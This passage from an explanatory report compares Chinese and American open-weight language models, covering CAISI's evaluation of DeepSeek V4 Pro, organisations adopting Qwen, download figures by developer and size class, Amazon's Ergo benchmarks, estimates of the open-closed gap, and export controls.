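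The finding on cost was out of date within eight months. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, compared DeepSeek's new model with GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

CAISI again found a Chinese model weaker than its developer had claimed. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Some of CAISI's tests are secret, so those can't have leaked into the training data.

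### Organisations that use Chinese models

Airbnb is the best-known American company to say publicly that it uses Qwen. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. The agent also used other models, including some of OpenAI's.

Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model. This is a larger commitment than a government makes by trying out a chatbot, because the programme will adapt the model to local languages and other organisations will then build on the result. Meinhardt and colleagues expect the decision to bring Alibaba's cloud business some customers from across Southeast Asia.

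Alibaba names the computer maker HP and the drug company AstraZeneca as customers in its marketing. In China, at least 72 local government bodies had connected DeepSeek models to their systems by March 2025.

Some American developers build on Chinese models and publish the result. In November 2025 the American start-up Deep Cogito released Cogito v2.1, a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face called it the leading American open-weight model of the time. Lambert and Brand classify models by the developer's headquarters, so it would count as American under their rule.

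These cases show that serious organisations use Chinese models for real work. They don't establish how common such use is, because companies choose what to announce and Alibaba has an incentive to advertise its successes. They would also barely affect the download counts, since Singapore's programme, for example, needs to download Qwen3 only once.

### American open-weight models after Llama

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, half a year after President Trump called R1 "a wake-up call". Until then, American officials had mostly debated the dangers of open-weight models. The plan treated them as a strategic asset and instructed CAISI to study Chinese models and their adoption, which led to the DeepSeek evaluation. The ATOM Project welcomed the change of tone but noted that it still needed "artifacts and actions".

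OpenAI supplied the first of these in August, when it released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Their early downloads were much higher than those of the Chinese models that made headlines. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking's downloads after a month were 10% of R1's at the same age and less than 5% of gpt-oss's. These figures imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads as R1 at that age.

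Nvidia, which makes most of the processors that AI runs on, became the most active of the other American developers with its Nemotron models. Lambert and Brand give these downloads up to March 2026:

| Developer | Counted from | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2025 | 79.0M |
| Nvidia | August 2025 | 30.7M |
| Ai2 | August 2025 | 14.8M |
| IBM | August 2025 | 8.6M |
| DeepSeek | July 2025 | 118.0M |
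| Alibaba (Qwen) | September 2025 | 616.7M |

The four American developers together had about 133 million downloads, somewhat more than DeepSeek but less than a quarter of what Qwen gained in a shorter time.

American models look much stronger within particular size classes. These were the most downloaded models in each class by 23 May 2026:

| Size class | Most downloaded model | Country | Downloads |
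|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | Qwen3-0.6B | China | 108M |
| 1B to 5B | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | China | 206.8M |
| 7B to 9B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | United States | 152.4M |
| 10B to 50B | gpt-oss-20b | United States | 68.3M |
| 50B to 100B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | United States | 21.6M |
| 100B to 250B | gpt-oss-120b | United States | 37.8M |
| Above 250B | DeepSeek-R1 | China | 24.8M |

The United States led in four of the seven size classes. Two of those leaders were Llama models from 2024, which had been collecting downloads for nearly two years. The other two, both from OpenAI, had been out for less than ten months, and no Chinese model of their size came close to their downloads. A company that wanted a recent 20B or 120B model and preferred a non-Chinese one finally had a good choice.

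Nvidia also did well in the 100B to 250B class. Two weeks after release, its Nemotron Super 120B had 19 times as many downloads as the tenth-placed model in the class had at the same age, and after 60 days it still had 11 times as many. The United States has found no successor to Llama among small models. Ai2, IBM and Google all publish them, but none has seriously challenged Qwen in the two smallest classes.

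### Ergo and the gap in December 2026

On 1 December 2026, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and office work. According to *Amazon launches Ergo* (Paul, 2026), it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token. Amazon's licence lets anyone run, change and share the model for free, including in commercial products, if they follow an acceptable use policy.

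Amazon compared Ergo with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese open-weight model, and with several others. A selection of the results:

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM 5.3 | Muse Spark Open | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's own programming test) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 28.1 | 85.3 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 56.6 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a command line) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 5.1 | 65.2 |
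| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 70.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 62.2 | 49.7 | 76.4 |

Ergo came first among open-weight models on all three of Amazon's private tests, but Kimi beat it on eight of the nine public ones. Amazon argues that its private tests are fairer because it keeps their data out of training, which is reasonable. But the tests consist of tasks from Amazon's own businesses, and Amazon presumably built Ergo with such tasks in mind. Ergo has a clearer advantage in speed. On the private programming test, it averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, while Kimi averaged 21.7 minutes and $1.58.

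Meta also appears to have kept its promise to publish a version of Muse Spark, since Amazon lists Muse Spark Open among the open-weight models in the table. That model was well behind Ergo and both Chinese models on all five tests shown.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago the best closed model had reached the same score as each open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed American models. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind them, or about twelve weeks behind Kimi.

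Other estimates of the gap between open and closed models range from four months to eight:

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | The same, in cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |
| NIST | Best Chinese and American models, spring 2026 | About 8 months |

Epoch AI combines many published benchmarks, on which open-weight models do well. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer delay than Epoch AI did, in cybersecurity, where CAISI had also found Chinese models weak. CAISI's figure is the longest, partly because its secret tests are harder to prepare for.

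By 5 December, Ergo had been out for four days, too short a time for useful download figures. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) notes that its weights are on Hugging Face, so the Hub will count its downloads. They are unlikely to affect the national totals much. Even at half a byte per parameter, Ergo needs 550 gigabytes of memory, while three quarters of downloads in the ATOM series go to models that need less than 5 gigabytes. Ergo competes with Kimi and GLM for companies that own or rent large servers. To reduce Qwen's lead in downloads, an American company would need a popular model that runs on a laptop.

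### Limits on chips and on releases

Since October 2022, American export controls have restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips, which affects large models most. According to Luong, xAI trained Grok 4, the most demanding American model of 2025, with about 33 times as much computation as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, its Chinese counterpart. The small Qwen models that dominate the Hub take far less computation to train. But Alibaba made the small Qwen3 models by distilling its two strongest ones, so a lasting chip shortage would eventually hold back the small models too.

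So far, US export controls have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. In January 2025 the US government put Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it. In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time. It was about as good as GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025. The chip shortage also pushed Chinese companies towards mixture-of-experts designs, which get more out of each processor.

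Washington debated going further in the summer of 2026 by imposing a ban, but decided against it, Mozilla reported in September. Any ban on open-weight models would be hard to enforce because people already have copies of the files, and Alibaba's Apache 2.0 licence lets them make more. The government could stop its own agencies and large companies from using a model, but it could hardly stop a student from running one on a laptop.

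Beijing could also cut off the supply of new open models. Meinhardt and colleagues saw no sign in December 2025 that the Chinese government planned to, but they thought a serious accident or security threat could make it restrict open releases quickly. It had reportedly already limited foreign travel by some DeepSeek executives. Airbnb and Singapore could keep using the Qwen models they have, as people still use Llama models from 2024, but they would have to look elsewhere for newer models.
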